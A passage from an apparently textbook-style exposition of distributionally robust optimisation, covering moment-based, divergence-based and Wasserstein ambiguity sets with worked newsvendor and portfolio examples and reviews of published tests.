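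Goh and Sim (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Its Tractable Approximations*, made linear decision rules more flexible. Suppose our newsvendor orders 122.5 units and must cover any shortage with emergency purchases after seeing demand. Demand lies between 40 and 160, with mean 100 and standard deviation 30. Purchases can't be negative, so the cheapest linear rule rises from 0 at a demand of 40 to 37.5 at a demand of 160. Under this rule the newsvendor buys 18.75 emergency units on average, and knowing the standard deviation does not lower that figure.

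Goh and Sim's first improvement treats the amount of demand above 100 and the amount below it as separate uncertain quantities, so the rule can respond to each. The seller now buys nothing when demand is below 100, and 0.625 units for each unit above it. The amount of demand above the mean averages at most half the standard deviation, or 15, so average purchases are at most 0.625 × 15, or about 9.4.

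Their other improvement allows piecewise linear rules, such as buying the larger of D − 122.5 and zero. The problem then contains the expected positive part of a linear function, which Scarf bounded. In this example the bound is 7.5, and no rule can do better in the worst case. With many uncertain quantities, Goh and Sim's method gives an approximate solution whose guarantee still holds for every distribution in the set.

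### Probabilities, medians and other information

Variance is a poor summary when demand has occasional extreme values. A manager may find it easier to say that demand will be between 70 and 130 on at least nine days out of ten.

In 2014 Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Melvyn Sim proposed a standard form for sets that can include this kind of statement. It combines linear conditions on expected values with upper and lower limits on the probability that the outcome falls in each of several convex regions. Suppose mean demand is 100, demand lies between 40 and 160, and the manager's statement is true. For an order of 122.5, the worst distribution puts probability 0.55 on a demand of 70, 0.35 on 130 and 0.1 on 160. The expected shortage is 6.4, compared with 18.75 without the manager's statement. The best order drops from 160 to 130, and the guaranteed profit rises from 680 to 710.

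The form also allows auxiliary random quantities, which can express nonlinear conditions. For example, to require that demand D differ from 100 by at most 24 units on average, one adds a quantity U that is never less than |D − 100| and has an expected value of 24. The form can also express conditions on medians and on other statistics that a few extreme observations cannot distort.

The problem is tractable for a wide class of costs if every two regions are either separate or have one strictly inside the other. If regions partly overlap, it is NP-hard in general, and Wiesemann, Kuhn and Sim give a more cautious approximation that is tractable. Zhang, Li and Han (2025), for example, extend these methods to later decisions that must be whole numbers in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Integer Recourse*.

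### Why these sets do not shrink to the truth

As data accumulate, γ₁ approaches zero and γ₂ approaches one, so Delage and Ye's set approaches the set of all distributions that have the true mean and at most the true covariance matrix. More data cannot shrink it beyond that limit, so it still includes some distributions that look nothing like the data.

For normal demand this hardly matters to the newsvendor's choice, since Scarf's order is nearly as good as the best one. But the guarantee stays at 680 even after a million days of records show that the order earns about 716. The investor with normal returns is worse off, because the multiplier in the worst-case VaR stays at 4.36 however long the price history is. An investor who sets aside the worst-case VaR in cash holds $64 against a loss when about $20 is enough.

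The order can also stay wrong however much data the seller collects. If demand is really 90 on nine days out of ten and 190 on the tenth, a seller who uses only the moments keeps ordering 122.5, although an order of 90 earns more on average. Sample-average approximation finds the order of 90 whenever at most a fifth of the recorded days had a demand of 190, which has a probability of about 99 per cent after 50 days. Statisticians call a method consistent if its answer converges to the right one as data accumulate. Delage's second 2011 talk listed as an open question whether a tractable robust method could be made consistent.

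One response is to use more moments. If demand is bounded, all its moments together determine the distribution, but any finite list usually leaves many candidates. Delage and Ye (2009) tried this on a portfolio problem where they knew the true distribution, which had 10,000 points to average over. Exact moments up to the fourth or higher make the problem intractable, so they used a larger set of distributions that a semidefinite program can handle.

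| Highest moment used | Average error in the estimated objective | Average loss from the chosen portfolio | Seconds to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | −3,000% | 0.06% | 0.6 |
| Fourth | −6% | 0.006% | 3.3 |
| Sixth | −4% | 0.006% | 24 |
| Full distribution | 0 | 0 | 8 |

With only two moments the worst-case estimate was useless as a forecast, yet the portfolio it led to was almost as good as the best one. Two moments may therefore be enough for choosing a portfolio, but they may not be enough for deciding how much money to hold in reserve. Adding higher moments greatly improved the estimate, but it also makes the theoretical limit on computing time grow faster with the number of shares. Doubling that number multiplies the limit by about 90 with two moments and by about 8,000 with four. Nie, Yang and colleagues (2021) solve problems whose costs are polynomials in the decision through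 a sequence of approximations, and prove that these converge to the exact answer under certain assumptions.

Higher moments are also hard to estimate. Another approach requires every distribution in the set to be within some distance of the data as a whole. Cheramin, Cheng and colleagues combine the two approaches in *Computationally Efficient Approximations for Distributionally Robust Optimization under Moment and Wasserstein Ambiguity* by also limiting the Wasserstein distance between the data and each distribution in a moment set. This limit excludes the most implausible distributions and makes the method consistent.

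## Sets that reweight the observed data

A moment set uses only a few numbers computed from the data, while a divergence set contains every distribution close enough to the whole empirical distribution. Suppose a seller has recorded demands of 60, 85, 95, 100, 120 and 140, which average 100. The empirical distribution gives each a probability of 1/6, and the seller guards against other probabilities for these values.

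### Measuring how far the probabilities have moved

The most common measure is relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P gives value i the probability p_i, and the value's share of the observations is p̂_i, then

R(P, P̂) = the sum over i of p_i·log(p_i/p̂_i),

with natural logarithms. It is zero only when P equals the empirical distribution P̂. Doubling the probability of a demand of 60 to 1/3, and reducing the other five equally, gives a relative entropy of 0.08.

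Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2011), in *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities*, which *Management Science* published in 2013, treat a whole family of such measures:

D(P, P̂) = the sum over i of p̂_i·φ(p_i/p̂_i),

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. Each choice of φ gives a different divergence.

| Divergence | φ(t) | Term for value i | Can an unobserved value receive probability? |
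|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | t log t − t + 1 | p log(p/p̂) | No |
| Burg entropy | −log t + t − 1 | p̂ log(p̂/p) | Yes, if listed as possible |
| Modified chi-squared | (t − 1)² | (p − p̂)²/p̂ | No |
| Hellinger | (√t − 1)² | (√p − √p̂)² | Yes, if listed as possible |

Burg entropy is relative entropy with the two distributions exchanged, R(P̂, P).

### What the worst case does

For a fixed decision, let ℓ_i be the loss when value i occurs. An opponent chooses the probabilities to make the expected loss as large as possible while keeping the relative entropy within the radius r. To solve this, charge the opponent a price λ for each unit of relative entropy above r, and refund λ for each unit below it. At a given price, the opponent's best choice makes p_i proportional to

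p̂_i·e^(ℓ_i/λ).

So every observation's weight is multiplied by a factor that grows with its loss. Substituting these weights and choosing the price that gives the lowest bound yields the dual:

worst-case expected loss = min over λ > 0 of λr + λ·log(the sum over i of p̂_i·e^(ℓ_i/λ)).

The two sides are equal for every positive radius. With λ fixed, this is the multiplier rule described earlier, apart from the constant λr. The seller can minimise over the order and λ together, and this joint problem is convex if the loss is convex in the order. Ben-Tal and colleagues derive a similar formula for every φ, in which a function computed from φ replaces the exponential.

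With the usual price of 10 and unit cost of 2, sample-average approximation gives an order of 120, which covers five of the six recorded demands. The table shows the worst case for that order when r = 0.1 (λ is about 484). The last column adds the requirement that mean demand stay at 100.

| Demand | Profit from ordering 120 | Observed share | Worst case | Worst case with mean 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
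| 60 | 360 | 16.7% | 32.3% | 25.0% |
| 85 | 610 | 16.7% | 19.3% | 15.2% |
| 95 | 710 | 16.7% | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 760 | 16.7% | 14.1% | 11.3% |
| 120 | 960 | 16.7% | 9.3% | 7.6% |
| 140 | 960 | 16.7% | 9.3% | 28.5% |
| Expected profit | | 727 | 631 | 703 |

Without the requirement on the mean, the opponent nearly doubles the probability of the least profitable day, and mean demand falls to 89. The order with the best guarantee is then about 112, which is below the sample-average order and improves on its guarantee by less than 1. With the mean fixed, as in Scarf's problem, the opponent can lower expected profit only by increasing the expected shortage, so it puts extra weight on a demand of 140 and balances this with extra weight on 60.

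### Why a demand of 150 gets no probability

Nobody has yet recorded a demand of 150, so its observed share is zero. If a distribution gave it a probability of even 0.01, the relative entropy would contain the term 0.01·log(0.01/0), which is infinite. The distribution would therefore lie outside the set for any finite radius.

A larger radius only lets the opponent move more weight among the six recorded demands. At r = log 6, or about 1.79, the set contains every distribution on those six values, including the one in which demand is always 60, so increasing the radius further changes nothing. The seller then orders 60 and is guaranteed a profit of 480, but the guarantee fails if demand can be 50.

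The seller also never orders more than 140, however cheap the goods are. If demand is actually normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 30, it exceeds 140 on about 9 per cent of days, and a seller with a critical ratio of 0.99 should stock 170.

Exchanging the two distributions in the divergence allows unrecorded demands to have positive probability. Under Burg entropy, giving 150 a probability of 0.05 and dividing the rest equally among the recorded demands produces a divergence of log(1/0.95), or 0.051. A radius of 0.1 allows unrecorded demands a total probability of up to 9.5 per cent. But the seller has to list 150 as a possible demand beforehand, and if the list also contains 1,500, the divergence treats the two values alike. Taking account of how far demand has moved requires a different kind of distance, such as Wasserstein distance.

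### How the radius has been set, and what the tests found

Calafiore (2008), in *Ambiguous risk measures and optimal robust portfolios*, applied relative entropy to investment. The investor has an estimated distribution of returns over a finite list of scenarios and knows that the true distribution lies within a distance d of it, where d is an input to the model. The investor minimises the worst case of a weighted combination of risk and mean return, measuring risk by either the variance or the average absolute deviation.

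According to the review *Robust Portfolio Selection Problems* (2021), the absolute-deviation version is convex in the portfolio for any given distribution, so Calafiore could solve it in polynomial time by repeatedly using slopes to cut away worse portfolios. Ben-Tal and colleagues object that this method nests one optimisation inside another, whereas their dual gives a single problem.

*Model risk in mean-variance portfolio selection* (2019) gives an explicit solution for the worst case over a relative entropy set of distributions. The robust portfolio is the same as the ordinary one when the investor wants only the lowest variance, or when all the shares have the same mean return.

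Ben-Tal and colleagues choose the radius so that the set is a confidence region for the true probabilities. For relative entropy or Burg entropy, N observations and m possible values, the radius is

r = χ²/(2N),

where χ² is the 95 per cent quantile of the chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. With six possible values this quantile is 11.07. If each of the six demands had occurred ten times, r would be 0.092, close to the radius in the example. With only six observations it is 0.92, and the seller orders 85 for a guaranteed profit of 484, hardly more than with no information beyond the list of values. The formula is also only an approximation for large samples, and Ben-Tal and colleagues suggest a correction for small ones.

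They tested the method on a seller with 12 products, each with a demand of 4, 8 or 10. They computed orders for sample sizes from 10 to 1,000 and evaluated them under 10,000 randomly drawn probability vectors. When the seller maximised total profit, the robust orders earned less on average in small samples and almost the same in large ones. When the seller maximised the profit of the least profitable product, the robust orders did better on average, varied much less and avoided substantial losses. A single bad estimate can ruin the result for the least profitable product, while errors across products partly cancel in the total.

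The test favours the robust orders, because the probability vectors were drawn around the estimate so that about 95 per cent fell within a chi-squared set of the usual size. We can also learn little from it about scarce resources, because the seller's budget was 1,000 and stocking ten units of every product costs only 600.

*Likelihood Robust Optimization for Data-driven Problems* starts from a different idea. Wang, Glynn and Ye keep every distribution under which the recorded data would have been sufficiently likely. If value i occurred N_i times, the condition is

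the sum over i of N_i·log p_i ≥ γ.

The left-hand side is largest when each p_i equals the observed share, and it falls short of that maximum by N times R(P̂, P), so the likelihood set is a Burg entropy set. The threshold γ comes from the same chi-squared quantile. In Bayesian terms, with a uniform prior over all probability vectors, the set contains the true vector with a probability of about 95 per cent given the data.

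For their newsvendor test, they drew 1,000 demands from a normal distribution and 1,000 from an exponential one, cut off at 0 and 200. Each unit of leftover stock or unmet demand cost 1. The table shows how much each order's expected cost exceeded the lowest possible cost under the true distribution.

| Method | Order, normal demand | Extra cost | Order, exponential demand | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
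| Likelihood set | 56 | 0.8% | 46 | 3.5% |
| Likelihood set with sample mean and variance | 54 | 0.4% | 41 | 1.4% |
| Scarf's rule | 53 | 0.2% | 50 | 6.2% |
| Sample-average approximation | 50 | 0.3% | 37 | 0.2% |

The likelihood set beat Scarf's rule on skewed demand because it used the shape of the data, but sample-average approximation had a lower cost than the likelihood set in both cases. This is partly because the test used 1,000 observations, which leave little uncertainty about the distribution, while the chi-squared rule allows for errors in some 200 separate probabilities, giving a radius of about 0.12. The test also used only one sample from each distribution.

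Their second test used 30 shares from 2001 to 2004. In each of 100 experiments, the investor chose a portfolio each day from four random shares, using the previous 30 days of returns. The likelihood method earned more than a mean-variance portfolio in 58 experiments and more than equal holdings in 60. These margins could easily be due to chance, since the experiments drew on the same 30 shares and the same years. The likelihood method's daily returns had a standard deviation of 2.3 per cent, against 1.5 per cent for equal holdings, and it put all the money into one share 52 per cent of the time.

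### The large-deviations argument for relative entropy

These tests do not determine which divergence to use. Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2021), in *From Data to Decisions*, give the strongest theoretical argument for one divergence. They look for the best of all methods that turn data into a cost estimate, including those that do not use a set of distributions.

A predictor is any continuous function that takes a decision and the empirical distribution and returns an estimate of the decision's expected cost. A predictor disappoints when the true expected cost is higher than the estimate. Sample-average approximation disappoints about half the time for a fixed decision, however large the sample, because its errors are equally likely to go either way. Van Parys and colleagues require the probability of disappointment after T observations to shrink at least as fast as e^(−rT), for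 every decision and every possible true distribution. Among the predictors that meet this requirement, they look for the one with the lowest estimates.

There is exactly one, and its estimate is lowest for every decision and every possible data set at once. It is the worst-case expected cost over all distributions P with

R(P̂, P) ≤ r.

The proof uses Sanov's theorem. If the true distribution is P, the probability that T observations produce an empirical distribution near another distribution P′ is roughly e^(−T·R(P′, P)).

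If the predictor disappoints, the true distribution must lie outside the set, so R(P̂, P) is greater than r. By Sanov's theorem, samples that far from the truth have a probability of at most about e^(−rT), so the predictor meets the requirement.

To see that no other predictor can do better, suppose that one gives a lower estimate for some decision and some empirical distribution P′. Then some distribution P has R(P′, P) below r and an expected cost above that estimate. If P is the true distribution, samples with empirical distributions near P′ occur with a probability that shrinks more slowly than e^(−rT). Since the predictor is continuous, it underestimates the decision's expected cost on all samples close enough to P′, so it breaks the requirement.

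The same set also wins when the data determine the decision as well as the estimate, which is the case where overfitting occurs.

The optimal set is the Burg entropy set, which takes the two distributions in the opposite order from the relative entropy set in the worked example. Van Parys and colleagues criticise the order in the worked example, which is more common, because it excludes distributions that could have produced the data but include outcomes not yet observed. They count the likelihood paper among the works that use the common order, but the formula in that paper defines the same set as their theorem.

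The dual of the optimal set shows how unseen outcomes enter:

worst-case expected loss = min over α ≥ ℓ_max of α − e^(−r)·(the product over i of (α − ℓ_i)^p̂_i),

where ℓ_max is the largest loss over all possible outcomes, recorded or not. Suppose demand can be anything from 40 to 160 and the seller orders 120. At r = 0.1 the guaranteed profit is 628, and the opponent uses only the recorded demands. At r = 0.2 it is 583, and a demand of 40, which nobody has recorded, receives a probability of 7 per cent.

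The theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution and the decision maker knows a finite list of possible outcomes. The result for predictors still holds when the outcomes lie in a closed and bounded region. For decisions chosen from the data in that setting, Van Parys and colleagues proved only that the method meets the requirement after an arbitrarily small amount is added to its estimates. *Asymptotic Optimality in Data-Driven Decision Making* (2025) allows the data to come from several similar sources instead of a single distribution, and gives a newsvendor example.

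The criterion also concerns only how quickly disappointment becomes rare, so it is little guide to small samples. With d possible outcomes and T observations, the proven bound on the probability of disappointment is (T + 1)^d·e^(−rT). With six outcomes and r = 0.1, this bound is above 1 after 100 observations and does not fall below 5 per cent until there are 388.

The criterion also takes no account of the estimate's accuracy once the requirement is met. The radius stays at r as data accumulate, whereas the confidence radius of Ben-Tal and colleagues shrinks in proportion to 1/N. If the six recorded demands really are equally likely, an order of 120 earns 727 on average, but at r = 0.1 the estimate stays near 628 even after a million observations. A seller who accepts a constant 5 per cent chance of disappointment can use a shrinking radius. Van Parys and colleagues report Henry Lam's finding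 that, under a criterion of this kind, relative entropy has no special advantage and sets based on a chi-squared divergence are also optimal.

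## Sets measured by Wasserstein distance

Unlike a divergence, Wasserstein distance depends on how far probability has to move, so a distribution that shifts demand by a few units stays close to the data, while one with an extreme outlier may not.

### The cheapest way to move probability

A transport plan turns one distribution into another by specifying how much probability moves from each value of the first to each value of the second. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability moves under any such plan.

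The first section compared a demand that is 70 or 130 with equal probability and a demand that is 90 with probability 0.9 and 190 otherwise. Both have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, so Scarf's seller cannot tell them apart. The following plan turns the first distribution into the second by moving probability the smallest average distance.

| From | To | Probability moved | Distance | Probability × distance |
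|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 90 | 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| 130 | 90 | 0.4 | 40 | 16 |
| 130 | 190 | 0.1 | 60 | 6 |

The total is 32. Taking the probability for 190 from 70 instead of from 130 would raise it to 40.

To check that no plan moves probability an average distance of less than 32, take any function of demand whose slope stays between −1 and 1. Moving probability changes the function's average by at most the average distance moved. Let the function be 0 at a demand of 70, 20 at 90, −20 at 130 and 40 at 190, with straight lines in between. Its average is −10 under the first distribution and 22 under the second, so every plan has an average distance of at least 32. Kantorovich and Rubinstein proved that the largest difference in averages such a function can give always equals the smallest average distance a plan can achieve.

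The distance also has higher "orders", which are unrelated to the seller's order. The order-2 distance is the square root of the smallest average squared distance moved, so long moves count disproportionately. In the example it is about 34.6.

The ambiguity set contains every distribution within a Wasserstein distance r of the empirical distribution. For example, let the data be the six recorded demands from the previous section (60, 85, 95, 100, 120 and 140), with an order-1 distance and r = 5. Moving a probability of 0.01 from 140 to 150 gives a distribution at distance 0.1, which is in the set. Moving the same probability to 1,500 gives one at distance 13.6, which is not. Spreading each recorded demand evenly over the 10 units on either side moves probability by 5 units on average, so the set also contains continuous distributions. A relative entropy set around the data contains no continuous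 distributions, so it cannot include the true distribution if demand is continuous.

Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, illustrate the difference between relative entropy and Wasserstein distance with photographs. A poor camera loses contrast, and the decision maker sees only how many pixels in its picture have each of 256 grey levels. The relative entropy between the true picture and this record is 5.05, but it is only 2.33 for a picture too dark to make out. Any relative entropy set that includes the true picture therefore also includes the dark one. The Wasserstein distance is 30.7 for the true picture and 84.0 for the dark one.

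Wasserstein distance suits the example because low contrast changes every pixel a little. If a seller's records are accurate but contain too few rainy days, reweighting the records describes the error better.

### Pflug and Wozabal's portfolio problem

According to Pflug and Pohl's *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization* (2017), Georg Pflug and David Wozabal were the first to use Wasserstein sets in this way, in 2007. Their investor maximises expected return minus a multiple of CVaR and guards against every distribution of returns within a given distance of the recorded one.

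The set contains infinitely many distributions, so Pflug and Wozabal considered only those that put all their probability on the recorded returns. They then alternated between two steps. The first finds the best portfolio against a list of distributions, which initially contains only the empirical one. The second finds the worst distribution in the set for that portfolio and adds it to the list. The procedure stops when the second step finds no distribution worse for the portfolio than those already on the list.

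The first step is a linear program, but the second is not convex, because the formulas for the distance and for CVaR multiply unknowns together. A search can therefore stop at a distribution that is only locally worst, and the investor would then overestimate the guarantee. Pflug and Pohl also report that the method needs a large sample and a great deal of computation. It needs them partly because it can only reweight the recorded returns, which loses the distance's main advantage over a divergence.

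Wozabal's *A Framework for Optimization under Ambiguity* (2008) removed the restriction to recorded returns, but the resulting finite problems were still non-convex. Pflug, Wozabal and Alois Pichler later found the worst distribution explicitly for a class of risk measures that includes CVaR. This distribution shifts the returns of the investor's largest holdings, so the problem reduces to one linear program.

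### Putting a price on distance

A dual problem like the one for relative entropy removes the difficulty for a much wider range of problems. Let z₁, …, z_N be the data points and ℓ(z) the loss from a fixed decision when the outcome is z. For the order-1 distance,

worst-case expected loss = min over λ ≥ 0 of λr + (1/N)·the sum over i of s_i(λ),

where s_i(λ) = max over z of [ℓ(z) − λ|z − z_i|].

Here λ is the penalty an opponent incurs for each unit of distance. For a given λ, the opponent moves each data point separately to wherever the loss minus the penalty is largest. The term λr adds back the penalty on the distance r that the set allows. For the order-2 distance, the formula uses r² and squared distances.

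One half of the proof takes a few lines. Choose any distribution in the set, a plan that reaches it from the data with an average distance of at most r, and any price λ. Wherever the plan moves probability from z_i to z, the definition of s_i gives

ℓ(z) ≤ s_i(λ) + λ|z − z_i|.

Averaged over the transport plan, the loss is at most the average of the s_i plus λ times the average distance, and that distance is at most r. The right-hand side of the dual is therefore an upper bound on the expected loss for every λ ≥ 0, including the one that gives the smallest bound.

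To prove the other half, Gao and Kleywegt construct distributions that reach the bound. When the penalty per unit of distance is very high, the opponent moves no probability, and as the penalty falls the moves get longer. The average distance typically passes r at the penalty that minimises the dual. If it jumps from below r to above r there, the opponent can mix the shorter and longer moves so that the average is exactly r. Since every move is a best response to that penalty and the average distance is r, the expected loss equals the bound.

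For the newsvendor who orders 120, profit falls by 10 for each unit by which demand falls below 120. If the penalty per unit of distance were less than 10 and demand could take any value, the opponent would gain without limit by lowering demand. At a penalty of 10 the opponent gains nothing from moving demand, so each s_i is the recorded loss, and the bound on the expected loss is 5 × 10 minus the sample's average profit of 727. The opponent can reach this bound by lowering each of the five smallest demands by 6, which makes the average distance 5 × 6/6 = 5 and the expected profit 677.

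### Four papers on the dual

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *Data-driven distributionally robust optimization using the Wasserstein metric*, showed when the dual becomes a finite convex program. The paper appeared online in 2017 and in the journal's 2018 volume. It requires three things:

- The loss is the largest of finitely many functions, each concave in the uncertain quantities.
- The set of possible outcomes is closed and convex.
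- A norm, such as the sum of absolute differences, measures distance.

Under these conditions, finding the opponent's best response to one data point means maximising a few concave functions, and methods from robust optimisation convert each maximisation into ordinary constraints. The result is a linear program if the functions are linear, the possible outcomes are defined by linear inequalities, and distance is the sum or the largest of the absolute differences between coordinates.

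For the newsvendor with six recorded demands d₁, …, d₆, where demand cannot be negative, the program is to

minimise 5λ + (s₁ + … + s₆)/6

subject to s_i ≥ −8q, s_i ≥ 2q − 10d_i and s_i ≥ 2q − λd_i for each i, with q ≥ 0 and λ ≥ 0.

The first two constraints apply when the opponent leaves a demand unchanged, and the third applies when the opponent moves it to zero. The program has eight unknowns and is barely harder to solve than sample-average approximation. Its size doesn't depend on the radius.

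The number of functions can still grow quickly. The total shortage of ten products, for example, has 1,024 linear pieces, which is also a difficulty for Delage and Ye's method. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn avoid this by measuring distance as the sum of the distances for the separate products. The opponent's best response can then be worked out separately for each product, and each data point needs only 20 pieces. The program also stays manageable in size when a later decision responds to uncertain costs, but it can be exponentially large when the decision responds to uncertain demands.

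A general convex loss may not have a finite list of concave pieces. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that the worst-case expected loss is then at most the average loss over the sample plus the radius times the steepest slope of the loss. The worst case equals this bound if the outcomes can take any value.

In a 2018 paper, Chaoyue Zhao and Yongpei Guan also reduced the worst case to a finite problem. Gao and Kleywegt note that both papers assume a convex set of outcomes, a reference distribution made of data points and the order-1 Wasserstein distance.

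In a 2019 paper, Jose Blanchet and Karthyek Murthy replaced distance with a general cost of moving from one outcome to another, and allowed more general spaces of outcomes. The cost need not be symmetric. Sales records usually understate demand because they leave out customers who found the shelf empty, so a seller may want to assign a higher cost to lowering demand than to raising it. If lowering demand costs 2 per unit, an allowance of 5 can lower average demand by only 2.5, and the newsvendor's guarantee falls by 25 instead of 50.

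Gao and Kleywegt proved the dual for every order of distance, any reference distribution and very general kinds of outcome, in a paper that first circulated in 2016 and appeared in a journal in 2023. In one of their applications, an outcome is a list of arrival times, and the decision is when to switch a system on and off.

Another application uses a normal reference distribution for the $100 portfolio from the section on estimated moments, which has a mean gain of $6, a standard deviation of $16 and a 5 per cent VaR of about $20. If the opponent can move the shares' returns by half a percentage point on average, measuring each move by the share that changes most, it does best to push the worst 5 per cent of outcomes a little further out. This raises the VaR to about $37, compared with $64 in the worst case over all distributions with the same mean and covariance matrix.

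### The form of the worst distribution

The worst distribution usually stays close to the data. Gao and Kleywegt show that if a worst distribution exists, there is one that moves every data point whole, except for at most one that it splits between two places. With N data points, it therefore has at most N + 1 values. This is because the opponent is limited only by the total distance, and only the last point to be given any of it can get less than a complete move needs.

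For example, only one of the six recorded demands is 80 or less. The opponent maximises the probability of such a demand within a radius of 5 by moving the nearest demands first. The total allowance is 6 × 5 = 30. Moving 85 to 80 uses 5 and moving 95 to 80 uses 15, which leaves 10. Moving 100 to 80 would use 20, so only half of that point's probability moves. The probability of a demand of 80 or less rises from 17 per cent to 58 per cent.

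Gao and Kleywegt also compared worst-case distributions for a newsvendor who loses 1 on each unit left over or short, when demand lies between 0 and 100. They drew samples of 50 and 500 and set each radius so that the set would contain the true distribution with a probability above 95 per cent. A Burg entropy set put a large spike of probability on a demand of 100 because that was the end of the list of possible demands, and the spike was larger for the smaller sample. The Wasserstein set produced smooth tails, which Gao and Kleywegt consider more realistic. With the order-1 distance and a moderate radius, however, this seller's best order is still the sample median, the same as without any protection against error in the distribution.

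Sometimes no worst distribution exists. Suppose the seller has recorded one demand, 100, orders 120 and wants to bound the expected shortage over all distributions within a radius of 5. Moving a probability of 0.1 to a demand of 150 gives an expected shortage of 3. Moving 0.01 to 600 gives 4.8, and moving 0.001 to 5,100 gives 4.98. The bound is 5, but no distribution reaches it, because the first 20 units of every move add nothing to the shortage. This is a version of an example by Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, who prove that a worst distribution exists if the set of outcomes is closed and bounded, or if the loss is concave. If demand cannot exceed 160, the worst distribution moves a probability of 1/12 to 160, for an expected shortage of 3.3.

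Gao and Kleywegt give exact conditions for a worst distribution to exist when outcomes can be any list of numbers. They compare the minimising λ with the growth rate of the loss, which is how fast the loss rises per unit of distance for very distant outcomes. A worst distribution exists if λ is above the growth rate. If the two are equal, it exists only when the opponent's best responses can use up exactly the permitted distance. In the shortage example both are 1, but the only best response is to stay at 100, so the opponent cannot use up the permitted distance and no worst distribution exists.

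If the loss grows faster than the distance, the worst-case expectation is infinite for every positive radius. Suppose the loss from a shortage is the square of its size. Moving a probability of 5/k by k units gives an order-1 distance of 5 for any k, but it adds roughly 5k to the expected loss, which grows without limit as k increases. A seller with this loss needs a distance of order 2 or higher.

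### Why the newsvendor's order does not change

With an order-1 radius of 5 and the usual price of 10 and unit cost of 2, the best order for the six recorded demands is still 120, but the guaranteed profit falls from 727 to 677.

Lowering demand by one unit reduces sales by at most one unit, whatever the order. Moving demand by 5 units on average therefore lowers expected profit by at most 50. For any order of 60 or more, the opponent can cause the full loss of 50 by lowering demands that are already below the order, so the ranking of these orders does not change. Orders below 60 lose slightly less, but they cannot earn more than 480.

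Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, crediting Vishal Gupta, note more generally that if the outcomes can take any value and the steepest slope of a convex loss is the same for every decision, the robust decision equals the sample-average one at every radius. They suggest this could explain why sample-average approximation does surprisingly well in such problems.

The same holds for a risk-averse seller. *A data-driven distributionally robust newsvendor model with a Wasserstein ambiguity set* (Lee, Kim and Moon, 2021) gives formulas for the best order quantity for a seller with a CVaR objective under the order-1 distance, and for a risk-neutral seller under distances of every order. A seller who maximises the average profit over the worst half of outcomes orders 95, with or without the Wasserstein set. The radius of 5 lowers that average by 100, because the opponent can use the whole allowance on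 the worst half.

For investors, by contrast, the steepness of the loss depends on the portfolio. Suppose distance is the sum of the changes in the shares' returns. Lowering one share's return by a percentage point reduces the portfolio's return by that point times the share's weight, so the opponent lowers the return on the largest holding. Take two shares with recorded average returns of 6 and 5 per cent. An investor interested only in expected return puts everything into the first share if the radius is below one percentage point, and splits the money equally if it is above. Pflug and Pohl report that a high radius leads to equal holdings in general. They also find that the portfolio becomes concentrated when the investor knows each share's distribution and is unsure only about how the shares move together.

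Scarf's rule, applied to the mean (100) and standard deviation (25.3) of the same six demands, behaves differently from the order-1 Wasserstein rule. This table uses a price of 10 throughout.

| Unit cost | Order with an order-1 radius of 5 | Scarf's order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 140 | 225 |
| 1 | 140 | 134 |
| 2 | 120 | 119 |
| 5 | 95 | 100 |
| 8 | 85 | 81 |

The Wasserstein seller always orders one of the recorded demands, and never more than 140, however cheap the goods are. The set contains distributions with higher demands, but higher demand doesn't reduce the profit from a given order, so the opponent gains nothing by raising it. At very high critical ratios, the order-1 set therefore protects this seller against running out no better than the relative entropy set did.

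Scarf's order depends on the spread of demand because his set fixes the variance. A fixed variance penalises long moves of demand more than short ones, so the largest possible shortage changes with the order in a way that alters the ranking of orders. Scarf's set also fixes the mean, but adding a fixed mean of 100 to the Wasserstein set only halves the largest fall in profit. By the identity behind Scarf's bound, the expected shortage is half of E|D − q| plus a part that depends only on the mean. Moving demand by 5 on average raises E|D − q| by at most 5, so expected sales fall by at most 2.5 and profit by at most 25. This reduction is again the same for every order from 60 to 140, so the best order is still 120.

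### Limits on possible demand

Limits on demand can change how much the seller orders under the order-1 distance, usually in one jump. If demand cannot be negative, the guarantee from ordering 120 is 727 minus 10 times the radius, which reaches zero at a radius of about 72.7. The seller orders 120 at any smaller radius and nothing at any larger one. If demand is at least 40, ordering 40 guarantees a profit of 320, so the seller switches from 120 to 40 at a radius of about 40.7.

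The switch happens at a much smaller radius for a seller who minimises cost and counts lost revenue as a cost, as in Shapiro's version of the problem. Suppose demand cannot exceed 160. At a radius of 5, the opponent can raise demand on the days when it already reaches 120, which brings the worst-case cost of ordering 120 to about 323. Ordering 160 costs 320 and can never leave the seller short, so it is the best order. Without the upper limit on demand, the seller would keep ordering 120 at every radius.

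In *Comparative Analysis of Two-Stage Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Byeon (2025) observed similar behaviour in a problem of choosing where to build facilities. As the radius grew, the order-1 solution first matched the sample-average solution, then moved to the robust optimisation solution within a narrow range of radii.

### Order-2 distance

Under the order-2 distance, the order quantity changes as soon as the radius exceeds zero. With a penalty of λ per squared unit, an opponent who lowers a demand by t units takes 10t from the seller and incurs a penalty of λt². The opponent's best choice is t = 5/λ, for a net gain of 25/λ. Lowering the demand by half as much, h = 2.5/λ, without a penalty would give the same gain. The seller therefore orders as if each recorded demand were h units lower, which gives an order of 120 − h.

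The reduction lowers the guaranteed profit by 8h, the margin on the lost units. The charge for an allowance of r² = 25 adds 25λ = 62.5/h. The sum is smallest at h = 2.8, so the best order is about 117.2 and the guaranteed profit is 682. In general the order falls by

(r/2)·√(p/(p − c)).

Byeon derives this formula for a seller with a single recorded demand, and shows that under the order-1 distance the seller still orders the recorded amount. The reduction is larger when margins are thin, and would be 5.6 units at a unit cost of 8.

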